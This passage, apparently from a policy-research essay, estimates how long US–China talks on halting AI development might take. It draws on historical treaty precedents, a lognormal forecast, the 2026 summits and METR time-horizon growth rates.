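Together, these adjustments took only half a year off the average. The same proportional cut would turn 3.3 years into about three.

Guest pictured the forecast as roughly lognormal, which means that taking half as long as expected is about as likely as taking twice as long. If four years is the midpoint, the chance of signature within t years is:

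P(t) = Φ(ln(t/4) / 0.42)

Here Φ is the standard normal distribution function, and 0.42 is the spread that puts 90% of outcomes between two and eight years. This gives a 25% chance of signature within three years, 5% within two and 1% within eighteen months. The chance is about 0.1% within thirteen months, the time the oil-importing countries took to sign their energy agreement after the 1973 embargo. Those countries were mostly allies and had some earlier rules to build on. Even so, 0.1% seems too low for something governments have already done when a lot of money was at stake, and a 90% range starting at one year would be easier to defend than one starting at two.

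The four-year figure also applies only if both governments negotiate in earnest. Guest put the chance of that at about 40%, even if the public and policymakers in both countries were alarmed and at least ten people worked full time to promote the agreement. The United States and its allies would first have to agree informally on what they wanted, which Guest thought 60% likely. If they did, Guest put the chance of serious talks with China at 70%, which makes the chance of both 42%. These estimates imply that, even with widespread alarm, the two governments would probably not reach an agreement.

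### After signature

If the two countries signed, Guest thought there was about a 70% chance that within six months the agreement would be fully in force or governments would mostly be following it informally. Guest expected governments to be keen to reduce the danger, and thought they might start complying during the talks. The test ban supports this, since it entered into force 66 days after signature, but the Montreal Protocol took fifteen and a half months.

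Informal compliance is easier to achieve than working inspections, and Guest had not studied how long inspections take to set up. A later forecast, which built on Guest's work, allowed six to twelve months for full oversight. Its initial guess for the negotiation was one to two years, but it adopted Guest's estimate of four years because Guest had done more research.

### Newer forecasts and the talks of 2026

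More recent forecasts mostly address whether the United States and China will reach an agreement, not how long negotiations would take. In July 2025, users of the forecasting site Metaculus (2024) put the chance of a signed treaty at 19% by 2030, 30% by 2035 and 40% by 2040. A month later, Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures* showed a 16% chance that both countries would be party to one by 2030, and 25% by 2035. Any treaty that controlled or monitored AI development would count, including one much weaker than a halt. Neither forecast assumes a crisis, and both predate the diplomacy of 2026.

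That September, after a three-day summit in Washington, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to hold an AI dialogue in November. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, reported no major breakthroughs. On 19 November, Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed in Shenzhen to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). They discussed superintelligence but not how to define it. Just before the meeting, the United States had tightened its limits on exports of advanced AI chips to China. The leaders also agreed that humans should stay in charge of military AI, but Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, pointed out that neither government has explained how this will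 work.

This fits Campbell's (2026) prediction in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal* that a sweeping agreement to slow AI was unlikely but the two leaders might cooperate on its most dangerous risks. The meetings have produced a channel and some shared aims, which would save time at the start of a crisis, but they have not produced any treaty clauses.

It is also unclear whether Guest's four years have already begun. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an Associated Press poll from early October 2026 in which 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. People can want slower progress without accepting a ban on large training runs, so the poll does not show the level of alarm that Guest assumed. If historians later dated the alarm to September 2026, the four years would end in September 2030.

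### Three scenarios

The ranges below are inferences from past treaties, not published forecasts. Each covers the time from the shock to an agreed text, if governments reach one.

| Scenario | Range | Closest precedent | Where the precedent fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few parties, with a government draft | 3 to 12 months | Limited Test Ban Treaty, 9 months | It needed no inspectors |
| Few parties, without a draft | 1 to 5 years | Test ban talks of 1958–63, 4 years 9 months | They dropped the ban that needed inspectors |
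| Nearly all states, without a draft | 4 to 8 years or more | Pandemic Agreement, over 5 years and still incomplete | It restricts no weapon or major industry |

In the fastest scenario, one government has cleared a halt text with its own military and intelligence agencies before the crisis, and the other has already read it and objected to parts of it. The talks might then take only weeks. Most of the time would be spent waiting for a leader to change position, as Khrushchev did eight months after the missile crisis. Three months is a guess at how quickly a leader could do so if both governments were badly frightened. The range holds only if the draft already contains inspection clauses that both sides could accept. If those clauses are blank, the second scenario applies instead.

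As of the end of 2026, the second scenario is the realistic one for a halt that begins with the United States and China. Its lower limit comes from the energy agreement and its upper limit from the test ban talks, which opened without an agreed draft but came close to a treaty with inspections within eighteen months. Guest's average of 4.5 years is near the top of the range, and the average without the safeguards agreements, 3.3 years, is just above the middle. Two to three years seems most likely for governments under more pressure than those in Guest's reference classes. Longer talks are possible, since START took nine years, but governments that still have no text after five years are probably no longer responding to the shock.

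No precedent closely fits this case. The range draws on cases that each lack something important, so it deserves less confidence than the other two ranges.

A halt negotiated among nearly all states would probably take at least four years. The health-regulation amendments took that long after COVID-19, although their negotiators started from rules already in force. The Council of Europe's AI convention also took about four years, including two years of preparatory study, and it left out most of the difficult subjects. If the pandemic negotiators finish their annex on time in May 2027, they will have needed seven years and four months. There may be no upper limit, since states have discussed autonomous weapons for twelve years and still have no mandate to negotiate a binding text.

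The two scenarios without a draft can be combined. The United States and China could agree first and open the treaty to others afterwards, as the test ban's three original parties did. The halt could then begin before other countries joined, though they would have to accept terms they had not negotiated.

### How much AI could improve in the meantime

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to do it. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. If that continued for m months, the horizon would grow by a factor of 2^(m/3.6).

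*METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, gives METR's earlier estimate as a doubling every seven months. The table compares the two rates over the lengths of real negotiations and over Guest's forecast.

| Delay | Example | Doublings at 3.6 months | Growth at 3.6 months | Growth at 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | Chernobyl conventions | 1.4 | 2.6 times | 1.6 times |
| 9 months | Limited Test Ban Treaty | 2.5 | 5.7 times | 2.4 times |
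| 13 months | Energy agreement | 3.6 | 12 times | 3.6 times |
| 4 years | Guest's forecast | 13.3 | 10,300 times | 116 times |

Over five months, the choice of growth rate makes little difference. Public models could manage tasks of up to 27 hours in November 2026, and a 2.6-fold increase would raise that to 71 hours, or nearly two working weeks. If negotiators finished in five months, AI systems would probably still be similar to the ones they had set out to limit.

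Over four years, the same arithmetic gives about 279,000 hours, or roughly 140 years of full-time work by one person. Nobody could time a human on a task that long, so the figure has no clear meaning. Over the same period, the slower rate gives about a year and a half of work. The two results differ by a factor of 89, although the doubling times differ by a factor of less than two.

Even a small error in the doubling time compounds over several years. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis with more realistic uncertainty about how long people need for each task, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. An error of that size matters little in a forecast of a few months, but over four years, a 10% error either way in a doubling time of 3.6 months makes the growth anything from about 4,500 to 29,000 times. The horizons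 themselves are less certain than the trend, because a systematic error in the human times could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, or about four months of progress at the current rate.

A doubling may not always represent the same amount of progress either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Progress could be similarly uneven for tasks that take months, which nobody has measured well.

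Even forecasts for a single year have been unstable. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. By March a new model had reached about 12 hours (interval 5.3 to 66), and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called the forecast much too conservative. In November METR measured 27 hours, close to the original prediction, though it had by then added harder tasks. *METR Time Horizons* expected progress to slow in 2026 or 2027, once developers were using a sizeable share of their compute for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. METR's November 2026 figure showed no sign of a slowdown.

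Progress might also speed up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times), according to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't easily judge whether the acceleration will continue.

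A longer time horizon on test tasks also doesn't translate directly into the same ability at work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times longer than those in OpenAI's data and 41 times longer than those in Google's. If the gap stayed at 33 times, performance at work would lag the trend by about eighteen months, giving negotiators that much more time. Naam argues that the gap is widening, but uses little data from Anthropic, where METR found the acceleration.

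The comparison supports only a modest conclusion about long talks. A treaty agreed within a few months would apply to AI systems fairly similar to those that caused the alarm, but if talks took four years, it would apply to systems whose abilities nobody can now predict, and negotiators would have to keep revising their definitions.

### What an interim stop would change

All these figures assume that developers keep training larger models during the talks. If governments first declared a stop, as the nuclear powers did in 1958, most of the growth from larger training runs would end when it took effect. The 1958 stop began ten weeks after Eisenhower's offer, and a delay that long would allow about 0.6 of a doubling at the current rate.

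Algorithms would continue to improve unless the stop also covered research. At the threefold yearly gain in efficiency that Scher and colleagues assume, a fixed limit of 10^24 FLOP would after n years be equivalent to:

10^24 × 3^n FLOP at today's efficiency

That comes to 1.6 × 10^24 after five months and 8.1 × 10^25 after four years. An interim stop therefore works fairly well for a short negotiation, but in a long one governments would have to cut the limit by about two-thirds each year to keep it equally strict.

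The threefold figure might not hold during a stop. AI systems now do much of the research, and they could continue without any new large training run. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, notes that AI labour has already roughly doubled the speed of progress without a shortage of compute holding it back, but thinks one could still appear. Some new methods may also emerge only in larger training runs, in which case a stop would slow research too. Negotiators would want to know which effect was stronger, but nobody can tell from present evidence.

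The stop would also have to outlast the talks. The test moratorium lasted two years and ten months, and Guest's forecast gives only about a 21% chance that the United States and China would sign within that time. Scher and colleagues thought a joint halt might hold for a couple of years without enforcement elsewhere, and the forecast chance of signing in that time is 5%. If a government draft were ready, the talks would probably end before the stop did. Otherwise, governments would probably have to renew or strengthen the stop at least once before they had a treaty to replace it.

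### What could make the talks faster or slower

An AI disaster might frighten governments more than any shock in the record, and they might then act faster than any precedent. In the example from Fearon's model, raising each state's yearly cost of having no agreement from 5 to 50 would cut the expected delay from a year to:

1 / (0.1 × [1 + 50 + 50 − 1]) = 0.1 years

The model's estimate is about five weeks, but it covers only how long each side holds out for better terms, not the time needed to draft them. The Chernobyl experts needed 86 days from their mandate, even though they already had guidelines and the duties were far easier to draft. Both governments would also have to be afraid at the same time, because a less worried state can wait for the other to concede.

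The Cuban missile crisis is the best test of how much fear can help negotiations, and negotiators still failed that winter to agree on a few inspections. Fear seems to have helped most with the simpler treaty, which needed no inspections.

**AI may also speed up the drafting.** Guest allowed for this in 2023, when models were far weaker. A current model could produce a complete first draft in hours, check it against its annexes and compare each delegation's amendments. In the pandemic talks, a full draft on the first day would have saved at most 14 of the 40 months if the bargaining had gone no faster.

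AI might also shorten the bargaining by finding trades that neither side had noticed, but its record is weaker on work that is hard to check. METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A judgment about which concession a rival government could accept is similarly hard to check, and ministers may not want to rely on systems built by the companies they are about to restrict. Faster drafting would also do little to shorten delegates' consultations with their capitals, which African delegations insisted on holding before they would discuss a new draft of the pandemic annex.

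A halt with an end date would probably be easier to agree, since Bearce and colleagues found that open-ended agreements took twice as long to negotiate. Halving Guest's forecast gives two years, or 6.7 doublings instead of 13.3. The real reduction is probably smaller, because states may choose end dates for agreements that are already easier to reach. A short halt would still need most of the same inspections, unless it was so short that neither side could gain much by cheating.

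Distrust could make all these estimates too low. Guest adjusted only slightly for verification, assuming that motivated governments could work out the details during the talks, and thought that limits on compute would be easier to define than limits on software. That may be right about the technology, but in the test ban talks the scientists finished their first report in a summer, and the governments argued about inspectors for the next five years.

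Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that the two governments would not need to trust each other. A pact could work through shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, as long as each side was confident enough that the other was also constrained. That confidence would have to come from verification, which is why Scher and colleagues make it central to their draft. So even if Wagman is right, the two governments would still have to agree on access to data centres.

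Inspections would not settle who gains from a halt. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States must be prepared to threaten "throttling", or trade restrictions, to get a mutual deal. Threats can work quickly, as they did with Syria in 2013, but China can retaliate in ways Syria could not. It responded to American tariffs in 2025 by restricting exports of rare earths, metals that many industries depend on, and the two governments were still negotiating over the supply a year later.
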